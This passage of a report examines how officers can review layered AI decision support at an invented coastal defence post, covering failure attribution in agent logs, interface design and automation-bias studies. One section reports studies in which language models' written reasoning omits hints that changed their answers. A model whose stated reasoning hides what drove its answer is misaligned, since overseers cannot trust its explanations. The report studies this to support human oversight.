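*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, a 2025 white paper by engineers at Hensoldt and Fraunhofer, calls for transparency in the combination of layers as well as in each layer because of this difficulty. It offers explanations of results and plausibility checks as useful steps, but doesn't claim to have solved the problem. In its submarine example, it claims transparency mainly because every layer has an explanation, although its own standard also requires transparency in how the layers combine. The paired simulations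 address this better because they run each possible label through to the threat assessment.

An explanation of the combined system has to cover every step from the input to the final summary. At the post, engineers would blank out the shape, rerun the classifier, fusion engine, ranking module and language model, and compare the new summary with the original. They could do this without understanding how any of the components works inside.

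Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, doubts that people using a system in the field need explanations of this kind. He argues that explanations mainly help designers and troubleshooters, while soldiers need to predict when a system will work, which they can learn through training. He also warns that an explanation might make users think mistakes are less likely. His argument is persuasive for the simpler weapons he discusses, such as missiles that home in on radar signals. It is less persuasive for decision support, because training can teach the officer that the classifier is poor at dusk but not whether tonight's recommendation depends on the classifier.

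### Finding the faulty step in a chain of agents

Language-model agents are harder to analyse because they pass free text to one another and can turn an early mistake into a plausible later message. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for the task of identifying the agent and step responsible for a failed run from its log.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the first widely used test, a dataset called Who&When with 184 failed runs from 127 systems trying to answer real-world questions. The correct answer for each run is the earliest "decisive error", a step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours finding these steps, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their first answers.

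Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o. It was best at identifying the right agent when shown the whole log, and did so 53.5 per cent of the time. It was best at finding the right step when shown the log one step at a time, but succeeded only 14.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent for random guessing.

Naming the right agent is also weaker evidence than it appears. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, reading whole logs from the dataset's hand-built system, named the right agent in 60 per cent of cases but the right step in 7 per cent. An engineer who relied only on the agent's name would often fix the wrong thing.

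Results have improved a lot since then. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter trained on successful runs to pick out the most unusual fifth of the steps. A language model then reads only those steps and their neighbours. The best combination reached 72.3 per cent for agents and 50.0 per cent for steps on Who&When, the highest overall figures published for it so far.

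Longer runs remain difficult. In the 58 runs from the hand-built system, which average about 52 steps, the same combination found 31 per cent of the faulty steps. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 33 per cent by training a small network on the internal states of an open model as it reads the log. They found 19 per cent with GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, by showing it one step at a time. According to *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026), always naming the longest step also finds 19 per cent.

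Much higher scores exist, but they come from easier tests. Jin and colleagues reached 91 per cent on Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 runs in which researchers planted the errors (*CatchBench*, 2026). In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that planting an error can leave a trace. In 310 of the 311 runs in one group, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error. Models trained on those runs found at least 99.7 per cent of the errors, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. Xu and Gao didn't test Jin's method, so its 91 per cent may be largely genuine, but it is weak evidence of how well the method finds errors that nobody planted.

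A second dataset, AFTraj, mixes planted and natural failures. A simple classifier that read only the words of one turn at a time found 66 per cent of the planted errors but 20 per cent of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48 per cent of the planted errors and 55 per cent of the natural ones. A navy that buys a tool for finding such errors should ask for its score on natural failures.

A failure may not have a single faulty step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied 596 failures by customer-service agents. By replaying the runs, they could confirm a step that made success impossible in only 66 of them, or 11 per cent. In most of the others, the agent stopped while success was still possible. The usual labelling convention attributes those failures to a step near the end of the run, so a rule that always names the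 last step, whatever the run contains, was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time on their data. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failure can have several valid attributions.

The answer also depends on whether a later component was supposed to catch the mistake. Who&When attributes a failure to the earliest decisive error. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes it to a later checker if that checker was supposed to correct the error and didn't. Suppose the coastal post adds an agent to check the summary, and the agent lets the word "confirmed" through. The first rule attributes the failure to the language model that wrote the word, and the second attributes it to the checker. Both rules are defensible, so a report that names a component should also state which rule was used.

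Chen and colleagues' most useful result for designing a component record is about missing information. They collected 220 failures with full logs, including what each component received, its instructions and the design of the system. A language-model agent that searched the full logs found 30 per cent of the faulty steps, compared with 17 per cent when it had only the components' outputs. Letting it also re-run parts of the system, with the full logs, raised the figure to 33 per cent, so in this test recording the inputs helped far more than replaying them.

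*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses no labels. A model reads a failed run from a simulated retailer's back office, picks one step and proposes a different action. The original agent then continues from that action five times. The score is the success rate of these continuations minus that of five continuations from the original action, so a model gets no credit for luck on a second try. On 62 failures, the best of 13 recent models gained 51 points. The differences between models were too small to rank them reliably, and there were five failures that no model could repair.

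In almost all these tests, the model is told that the run failed, but an officer deciding about a boat doesn't have that information. Canale and Soulis also had five models monitor runs as they happened, with the outcome still unknown. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the best at diagnosing failures afterwards, was the worst of the five at preventing them. All this research uses civilian tasks, and nobody has published comparable figures for a military chain.

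### Whether written reasoning shows what drove the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can leave out things that influenced the answer. Researchers test for this by planting something that sways the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) arranged sample questions so that the right option was always "(A)". The models became more likely to choose "(A)" on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

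Models trained to reason are better at reporting what influenced their answers, but still not reliable. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) put hints about the answer into the prompts. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39 per cent. Those models are now well out of date, and the rates for current ones may differ. The studies still show that a fluent, sensible explanation can leave out what decided the answer.

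Written reasoning can still help to locate an error. When Xu and Gao removed an agent's reasoning from its logs, three language models became 42 to 46 percentage points less accurate at finding the faulty step. Engineers should therefore keep the reasoning in the log and treat it as a clue to check against the inputs.

At the coastal post, engineers can check the language model's stated reasoning by changing an input. If the reasoning gives the camera's label as the grounds for "confirmed", they can change the sensor count from three to one, keep the label the same and generate the summary twenty times with each count. If "confirmed" appears in 18 summaries with three sensors and 2 with one, the count mattered a great deal, even though the model's reasoning attributed the word to the label.

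### Time and access

Suppose one run of the post's whole chain takes five seconds. The figures for the first three methods below cover its three sensor reports, with one run per combination:

| Method | Access needed | Work involved |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of evidence | The engine's starting odds and ratios | One sum, no extra runs |
| Removing one input | Permission to run the system on altered inputs | 3 extra runs, 15 seconds |
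| Shapley values | The same | 8 runs, 40 seconds; with ten inputs, 85 minutes |
| A model reading an agent log | The full log, including what each agent received | One or more readings of the log |
| Replaying an agent's steps | A copy of the agents and their surroundings that engineers can restore | 10 partial runs for each step tested, as in *ReplayRCA* |

The system can calculate weights or removal results before the officer opens the record, so this need not take any of the ten minutes. Repeating each run to account for the language model's randomness would multiply the calculation time, but engineers can avoid this by stopping each run at the fusion engine, where the estimate is a number. Shapley values are more useful before the system enters service, when engineers are looking for inputs that duplicate or depend on one another.

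Reading agent logs takes longer. In the Who&When tests on the hand-built system, showing GPT-4o the whole log used about 17,000 tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), and going through it step by step used about 88,000. That is practical after an incident, but a method that is wrong at least half the time is a poor basis for deciding whether to stop or send a patrol vessel.

Replay is also limited by what was recorded. *ReplayRCA* could restore its simulated retailer exactly, but engineers cannot do the same for real conditions at sea at dusk. They can replay recorded frames, echoes and pulses, but these do not show what the boat's crew would have done if the patrol vessel had stayed at the pier. Replay and removal also both require the right to run a supplier's component on altered inputs, so the contract should grant that right.

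## Designing the screen on which component inputs are shown

A complete component record is of little use to an officer if it takes eight clicks to reach. Designers have to decide what always stays on the screen, what opens on request, and how the officer will notice a disagreement, an old report or a missing source without searching for it. There is some evidence on these choices, but most of it comes from people working with one AI agent rather than six components.

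### Three published designs

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, the white paper from Hensoldt and Fraunhofer, contains three screen designs detailed enough to criticise. The engineers drew each screen and wrote a story around it as an illustration, not as a user test.

One screen is for an officer on a submarine. It shows the full periscope view along the top, an enlarged view in the middle and further information in a panel on the right. A box around each vessel shows its distance, label and the label's confidence score. In the story, the system labels two vessels as civilian but can't classify a third. It draws a red box around that vessel and opens a warning that gives both scores and notes that one mistake would harm the submarine and the other would harm civilians. The officer has to click a button to continue, and the software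 logs the click. The next view shows a heatmap for each possible label, which helps the officer spot the whaling harpoon on the bow. The officer then orders the submarine to dive out of the fishing boat's way.

This warning opens only when no label scores clearly higher than the others. The coastal camera gave "armed fast craft" 0.81 and "fishing boat" 0.15, which would probably not trigger it, although the shape on the foredeck is as doubtful as the harpoon was. A classifier can give a wrong label a high score, so the screen should always show the second label and the picture.

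The two-way warning can also mislead. To show that the design was feasible, the engineers chose one photograph of a whaling ship and described the classifier's results. Out of 20 possible vessel types, "training ship" scored 28 per cent and "patrol boat" 20 per cent. If the scores add up to 100, the other 18 types together received more than half. The white paper suggests that the classifier's training data included no whaling boats. Two bars marked "military" and "civilian" make this look like a close contest, when it would be more useful to tell the reviewer that no known type fits well.

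The camp-protection screen handles doubt better because it separates confidence about what an object is from confidence about what it is doing. An airborne sensor monitors the area around a military camp, and the map is grey so that the coloured tracks of moving objects stand out. When the officer clicks on a group to the east, the system shows high confidence that they are people but low confidence about their activity. "Playing" and "running" score about the same, and "digging" scores a little lower. Bars show which features contributed most to the result. The panel also indicates that more information is needed, so the officer points a camera at the group and sees children.

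When a vehicle that the officer has already seen turns towards the camp, its picture blinks red until the officer clicks on it. This is a good feature to copy because people don't naturally go back to something they have already judged. At the coastal post, for example, the estimate could fall from 0.91 to 0.50 a minute after the officer read it.

The third design, a chat window laid over a map, is the least suitable for reviewing components. In the white paper's example, an AI assistant reports an enemy armoured vehicle, which later stops near a school. The operator asks whether the vehicle is an eligible target, and the assistant says no because of the school. A second assistant opens a separate chat about a convoy and later reports that the convoy has passed certain coordinates and is now a valid target. The operator verifies this and approves. The white paper mentions map overlays, live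 footage and explanations, but does not describe what the operator checked.

The conclusion "valid target" combines a vehicle label, a position, a map of protected buildings and a reading of the rules of engagement. Any of these could be wrong, and an operator who sees the conclusion as a single chat message has to know which one to ask about. The evidence is also split between two scrolling conversations. Chat is useful for questions the designers didn't foresee, but it should appear beside the component results instead of replacing them.

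### Three levels of transparency

Most of the relevant experiments build on a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, divide what an operator needs to know about an AI agent into three levels:

1. What the agent is doing, including its current state, its goals and the action it proposes.
2. Why it is doing it, including its reasoning and the constraints it considered.
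3. What it expects to happen, including its chance of success and how uncertain its predictions are.

The levels borrow from the engineer Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, understand it and then project what comes next. Each of Endsley's steps builds on the one before, but Jessie Chen's team treats its levels as separate kinds of information and suggests that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the expected outcome. The levels are not meant to make people trust the agent more, since someone who learns that an agent is unreliable ought to trust it less.

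The model suits a route planner better than a camera classifier, which has no goals and makes no forecasts, but it adapts fairly easily. For a component, the levels become what it reported, on what basis, and with what confidence. The model doesn't cover how much one component mattered to the combined result, because it assumes a single agent that has access to its own reasons. For example, the ranking module put the boat first because it received "hostile, 0.91". A screen could meet all three levels for the ranking module while the officer learned nothing about the camera.

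*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) extends the model to information the person gives the agent. If the agent gives its reasons, a person who knows that one no longer applies can tell the agent to ignore it. The equivalent at the coastal post is a switch that removes the camera's label from the sum and shows the estimate fall to 0.50.

### What the experiments found

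In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), college students directed several unmanned vehicles with help from an AI agent. For each mission, the agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as a second choice. Each student completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and plan A was wrong in three of every eight. The lowest level showed only the plans. The middle level added the agent's reasons, such as each vehicle's speed and coverage. The highest level also showed the agent's uncertainties, such as not knowing how fog would affect speed.

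Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence science agency, reports that when plan A was right, people accepted it 87 per cent of the time with reasons on the screen, 11 percentage points more than without them. Adding the uncertainties raised this to 89 per cent, which was not a reliable improvement. According to Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, people also accepted fewer wrong plans with reasons on the screen, whether or not uncertainties were added. Neither response time nor workload rose.

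The reasons therefore accounted for most of the benefit, at least for accepting correct plans. This casts some doubt on the suggestion that people in a hurry can do without them. A reason that fits in a few words should probably always be shown on the screen.

*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar test that added predictions and uncertainty in separate steps. People again performed best when the screen showed everything. Barnes and colleagues report that the gain was clearest when the agent was wrong and people needed to reject its plan, which is the situation a reviewer is there to catch. But decisions took longer as the screen showed more, and participants found it less usable once it included uncertainty. The researchers had moved much of the information to a separate area below the map, with more text and sliding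 scales, which may explain why the extra information slowed people down in this study but not in the earlier one.

More information can also do harm. In two experiments with a simulated convoy, an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes while participants watched for threats and answered messages. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also saw the reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw the recommendation, the reason, and the age of the report, such as one hour.

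When participants knew little about the alternative route, seeing the reason improved their choices and made them less likely to accept bad advice. Those who also saw the age of the report did about as badly as those who saw no reason, and they trusted the agent more than those who saw the reason alone. When participants knew about both routes, the explanations helped little and seemed to worsen the performance of people who rated themselves as prone to complacency.

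*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* offers the plausible explanation that the age of the information was ambiguous. An hour-old report of fog might mean that the fog has cleared or that it has thickened. Putting all nine fields of a component record on one screen is therefore risky, because even a true and relevant fact can make decisions worse if the reader doesn't know what follows from it.

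The same paper describes a study of a robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants understood and predicted the robot's behaviour better when the screen showed the robot's predictions as well as its reasons. Showing its uncertainty, partly as haloes around icons on the map, did not help further. The task didn't depend much on that uncertainty, so this is weak evidence against showing uncertainty in general.

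Target identification tasks are closer to the coastal post. In a 2014 study by Helldin and colleagues, also summarised there, people working with an automatic classifier identified more targets correctly when they could see how accurate and uncertain the sensors were, but they took longer and had a higher workload. Chen and colleagues cite a 2009 study of combat identification aids by Neyedli and colleagues, in which showing the automation's reliability led people to rely on it more appropriately. They also cite McGuirl and Sarter (2006) to support displaying confidence that changes with the situation. For the camera classifier, this would mean showing "untested in this light" at dusk instead of the same accuracy figure all day.

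Showing people a system's reasons and uncertainty usually makes them more accurate but sometimes slows them down. Workload rose in the classifier study but not in the Army study. Bhaskara concludes that the findings don't clearly establish how much information to show or which kind, and the later studies in this group don't resolve the question.

### From one agent to six components

It is unclear how far these results apply to a layered architecture. The convoy resembles one, because a person supervises RoboLeader, which supervises other vehicles. But the researchers varied only RoboLeader's own explanation and did not test whether people could find an error in what a vehicle had reported to RoboLeader.

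How much an explanation in words helps also depends on the kind of error. In Mercado's study, the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence message. Participants had received that information themselves, so they could compare it with the agent's reasons and notice the conflict. The officer at the coastal post has no message saying that the object labelled a gun mount is a net winch, and has to look at the picture to find out. An explanation in words may therefore help less at the post than it did in the laboratory, and source data may help more.

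Plan A was also wrong in 37 per cent of the missions, often enough to keep anyone alert. An officer whose system is wrong about one in every fifty boats will probably read the explanations less carefully.

The amount of reading also matters. If one component's reason takes five seconds to read, six take thirty. An officer with ten minutes has ample time for that, but an officer on the loop with thirty seconds to cancel an order would spend all thirty reading.

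Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues used a design that would suit a test of naval officers better than one in which students direct imaginary vehicles. They asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret a collision-avoidance system at four levels of transparency in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. A navy could test its own screen in the same way, using boats in place of traffic and planting some component errors.

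### Marking disagreement, age and gaps

Components rarely contradict each other outright, because they measure different things. The camera reports a type of boat, the tracker a course and the radio classifier a model of radar. At the post, all three results fit "hostile", so a flag based only on first choices would stay off. But the camera's second choice is a fishing boat, and the radio classifier's is a radar popular with fishing crews. A useful rule would raise a flag whenever the second choices of two components support the same innocent explanation.

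Such a flag needs a threshold, or it will appear beside every boat. If 30 of the 40 boats on a quiet evening have flags, officers will stop noticing the flags. Engineers can set the threshold by replaying a few weeks of recorded traffic and counting how many flags appear.

Results that keep changing cause a different problem. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) sets out a way to list, at the design stage, how messages from a machine to a person can fail. Its worked example is an invented tool that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers, and it was not tested with users. The recommended order may change too often or take too long to understand. If this keeps happening, controllers may start to ignore the tool or follow it without understanding it.

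The coastal post could easily have this fault. If the camera's score wavered around the fusion engine's 0.7 cut-off as the boat pitched, the estimate would jump between 0.50 and 0.91 every few seconds. The usual fix, which Larwood and colleagues also mention, is hysteresis. The engine might start using a label when its score rises above 0.75 and drop it only when the score falls below 0.65. This steadies the estimate but hides how close it is to changing, so the screen should also show a small graph of the camera's scores over the last minute.

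Given the convoy experiments, a timestamp alone seems a poor way to show age. The screen should also show what the age means for the decision. "Library entry of unknown age, newer radars may be missing" takes a second longer to read than "age unknown", but it gives the officer a reason to doubt the match. The screen could also use colour. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which green, yellow and red marked how reliable each piece of information was, given its age and the quality of the sensor. When the task was demanding, performance fell less among people who had this aid. Colour is quick to read, but it doesn't show whether the problem is age or poor light, so the screen should include the words as well.

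A missing source needs its own place on the screen, because people tend not to notice when something is missing. For example, the harbour office might have a list of boats due in that evening that the system can't access. The screen could show "Not checked: harbour office list" with a telephone number beside it, so the officer can call and ask. "No data" would be a poor label because it could mean that someone looked and found nothing.

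The guessed parts of a track are easier to draw. Chen's team describes an experimental control screen for unmanned vehicles that shows a proposed route as a dashed line, which becomes solid when the operator confirms the plan. The post's map could use a dashed line for the forty seconds when the boat was behind the ferry, and keep it dashed until someone confirmed that the same boat came out on the other side.

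### Drawing doubt

Changes in probabilities near 0 or 1 are hard to read. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but written as odds it is a rise from 19:1 to 99:1. When the post's own assessment came back from headquarters as if it were a new report, the estimate rose from 0.91 to 0.98. An officer who saw that change as odds, from about 10:1 to about 50:1, might well ask what new evidence had come in.

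Chen's team calls the research on displaying uncertainty "anything but clear", but suggests showing ranges or limits instead of single probabilities, and drawing them where possible. In an air traffic study the team describes, people did better when the screen drew the spread around an aircraft's speed and heading than when it gave a single probability, whether or not it also showed the logic behind that probability.

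The team also advises presenting military outcomes as chances of success, because people take more risks to avoid a loss. That advice doesn't fit target review, where missing an attacker and firing on a fishing crew are both losses, and wording that stresses one pushes the officer towards the other error. If tests have shown that the estimates match outcomes, the screen can show both figures, as in "of 100 boats like this, 91 hostile and 9 harmless".

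A position has a natural spread, but "armed fast craft" does not. For the fused estimate, the most informative drawing is probably a line from 0 to 1 with a mark for each thing that might be wrong:

- 0.91 if everything is as reported
- 0.50 without the camera's label
- 0.33 if the tracker joined two different boats
- 0.17 if the camera is looking at a fishing boat

The screen has to make clear that these marks are not a statistical range, because an officer could otherwise mistake the midpoint for the best estimate. Their advantage is that each one shows the officer something to check.

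Plain words in a fixed place take up more room than a single symbol that combines the component inputs, but users don't have to learn what they mean. One research team designed an icon that used panels, colours and positions to show five things at once, including disagreement about a risk, missing information and the quality of the evidence. Chen's team objects that users would have to remember too many combinations, and that two icons with different meanings could look nearly identical.

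### A layout for the coastal post

This layout and the post are both invented, and nobody has tested the layout. It assumes a desk-sized screen and an officer in the loop who has ten minutes for the review.

The picture of the boat takes up the left third of the screen because it is the evidence most likely to settle the matter. It has two frames, the ones in which the label "armed fast craft" scored highest and lowest. A heatmap stays hidden until the officer opens it, because it would draw the officer's eye to the part of the picture that the classifier used.

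The middle third has one row for each sensor:

| Component | Reported | Second choice | Weak point now | Estimate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera classifier | Armed fast craft, 0.81 | Fishing boat, 0.15 | Poor light, score untested in it | 0.50 |
| Radar tracker | Straight for the harbour mouth, 24 knots | Two different boats | No echoes for 40 seconds behind the ferry | 0.71 |
| Radio-emission classifier | Patrol-craft radar, 0.62 | Radar popular with fishing crews, 0.33 | Library entry of unknown age, newer radars may be missing | 0.67 |

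The flag, "Both classifiers' second choice suggests a fishing boat," appears above the rows. The line of possible estimates and the note about the harbour office's list appear below them. The last column shows the effect of removing one report at a time, so it can't show that a bad join in the track would also undermine the radio match. The mark at 0.33 on the line shows the estimate for that case.

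The fusion engine, the ranking module and the language model get no rows because they make no observations of their own. The officer can click on 0.91 to see the fusion engine's starting odds and ratios. The map, in the right third of the screen, shows the ranking with each boat's threat value, so the officer can see whether the second boat's value is close to the first's. It also shows the track with its dashed section and a clock counting down to arrival at the harbour mouth.

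The headline is a fixed template filled in from the records: "Possibly an armed craft. 0.91 hostile, 0.50 without the camera." The language model's summary goes at the bottom, labeled as written by software. An officer who has already read the three rows is in a good position to disagree with a summary such as "confirmed by three sensors", but one who reads the summary first may look to the rows for support.

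Each row has a switch. If the officer looks at the frames and decides the upright shape is a winch, they can use the switch on the camera's row to change its label to "fishing boat", and the estimate falls to 0.17. The screen keeps the old value beside the new one, and the log records who made the change. If a component later revises its report, its row blinks until the officer acknowledges the revision.

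Officers can open everything else, including the video, the faint echoes from behind the ferry, the recorded pulses and the full nine-field records. They might not open any of it, so the three rows show all their information without a click.

A phone screen has room for one frame, the headline and perhaps the camera's row. That may be enough to decide to send a patrol boat out to look. But it would leave out the bad join, the doubtful radio match and the unchecked source, so approval to fire should wait for a larger screen or for a second person who has one.

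## Making sure the reviewer checks, and has time to

The screen for the coastal post shows each component's report, its second choice and its weak point. The officer still has to read the rows and look at the picture before accepting the label. In laboratory experiments, most people check a machine's advice when they can open the evidence with one click, but a minority don't, and a few look at the right evidence without taking it in.

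### Experiments with the evidence one click away

In the closest experiments to this situation, from the Berlin Institute of Technology, participants supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system that mostly runs itself. When something breaks, an alarm comes on and an automated aid names the fault, such as a blocked valve. Participants can check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, and most faults take two to four readings to confirm or rule out. The diagnosis works like a component input, and the readings are source data that a trained person can understand.

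Bahner, Hüper and Manzey ran one of these experiments in 2008 with 24 participants. After a run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21 per cent of participants accepted the wrong diagnosis, which would be five people. Those who accepted it had generally checked less than the others throughout. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more.

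A larger experiment in 2010 gave similar results. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey trained 88 engineering students for about four hours, tested their skills on a second day and warned them always to check the aid. Half of the students then saw the aid fail once at the start of the main session. At the end, the aid gave everyone a wrong diagnosis. Two of the 44 students who had seen the earlier failure accepted this diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. Whether the aid had given 5 or 20 correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference.

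These students had recent training, an explicit warning and a session of about two hours at most. An officer who has seen the camera classifier get it right for three months may well check less.

Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them seem not to have properly taken in what they saw. Five people are too few for a reliable rate, but their results show why a log of opened images is poor evidence that someone checked them. The coastal post could ask the officer to record what they saw in the picture ("gun mount", "winch" or "can't tell") before the approval button works. This would take a few seconds, but officers might start choosing the same answer out of habit.

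Training on failures seems to help only with the kinds of failure people experienced in training. In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, 24 participants used a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some experienced missed alarms in training, while the rest only heard that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms later watched for them more carefully, but they checked the diagnoses no better. Manzey and colleagues report that 75 per cent of the participants in that study accepted a wrong diagnosis. An officer who has trained on false camera labels may therefore still trust a bad join in a radar track, so the training should include errors from every component.

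Having the aid do less may not help much. In another experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 56 students either no aid or one of three kinds. One kind only named the fault, another also listed the steps to fix it, and the most advanced carried out those steps once the student confirmed. Students failed to check properly with all three. The same paper describes an earlier study of pilots dealing with ice that did find a difference. Wrong advice misled pilots more when the aid recommended an action than when it only described the icing, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movement that the advice was wrong.

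People may also check more when a system will act without them. In a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, participants spent longer checking a system that carried out repairs unless they vetoed them. But participants with the veto had a fixed period in which to use it, so the extra checking may reflect the time they had, and the result may not favour putting the coastal officer on the loop.

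### Advice that nobody can check

The results are much worse when people have nothing to check. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for either enemy fighters or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times. The robot had told them that it could be wrong, but not that its opinions were random.

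| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

A humanlike body made little difference to how often people changed their answer. Online, they did so in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with an animated humanoid and 65.1 per cent with a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box. A summary on the coastal officer's screen could therefore be about as persuasive as a talking robot.

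Participants sometimes had reason to change their answers. On average they were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers, they received no feedback, and they thought the robot was better at the task than they were. But they had no evidence of the robot's ability. They were students and members of the public, and Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military identification. Still, their position was similar to that of an officer who receives "hostile, 0.91" and can't open the picture.

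Participants who first chose "civilian" changed their minds less often than those who first chose "enemy", which suggests some reluctance to kill on a machine's recommendation.

People's own accounts of using such advice are more reassuring. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, no participants with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and several said they distrusted its morals. But these are participants' statements about moral advice, whereas Holbrook's team recorded what people did with advice about what they had seen.

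### Cadets compared with the public

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task closer to the camera classifier's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time.

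People with a moderate background in AI followed its advice most often. Their estimated chance of switching peaked at 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. The survey compared different people and did not measure the effect of taking a course, so it does not show that short introductory courses would make a navy's reviewers more likely to follow AI advice.

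Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Those figures include trials in which the advice was right; when it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

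Training may explain part of that gap, but the cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 per cent, little better than guessing. The cadets still did better after the researchers adjusted for this difference. The two surveys took place three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

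The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure looks doubtful. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but their 516 cadet trials are close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524). If they counted all the easier trials, many of the "rejections" were cadets keeping a right answer that the AI had confirmed.

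But rejecting good advice is also dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew overruled it. A review procedure that only teaches officers to distrust the system could cause the same mistake.

The most useful result for a screen designer is that cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing", but in only 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. A note such as "score untested in this light" may therefore change what a trained officer does.

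In an older review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) were more pessimistic about training. They concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts alike, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The Berlin results fit this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since an early failure cut the share of students who accepted a wrong diagnosis from about 20 to about 5 per cent, but not to zero. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate. Improving the camera classifier would therefore make its mistakes rarer but each one harder to catch.

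### The time budget

Careful reviewers also need enough time. Suppose a regional headquarters takes over the reviews for a string of coastal posts, with three reviewers on watch. Calls, handovers and breaks take up a fifth of each hour, so each reviewer has 48 minutes:

3 × 48 = 144 minutes of review an hour

The posts send 60 recommendations an hour, and the reviewers have 144 minutes between them to check these, or 2.4 minutes each. A proper check covers four inputs: the camera label, the track, the radio match and the written summary. At 45 seconds per input, that takes 3 minutes. The reviewers can therefore fully check 48 recommendations an hour, and the other 12 go unreviewed or get a rushed check.

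If the reviewers spread their time evenly, they check about three of the four inputs in each case. They would probably tend to skip the same one, perhaps the radio match because it takes the most thought. An out-of-date radar library could then go unnoticed for months.

When officers are in the loop and must approve each order, no patrol vessel goes out for the 12 unreviewed cases, and those 12 boats arrive unexamined. When officers are on the loop, orders go out unless an officer stops them, so 12 orders go out unchecked. The log should therefore distinguish "approved" from "time ran out".

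An hourly average also hides the busy periods. Suppose the rate falls to 40 recommendations an hour, which needs only 120 of the 144 minutes. If 20 of them arrive within ten minutes as the fishing fleet comes home, they need 60 minutes of work, but the team can do only 24 in that time. Clearing the rest takes another 15 minutes, even if nothing new arrives. A boat that was ten minutes from the harbour mouth when it joined the end of the queue will get there before its review is finished.

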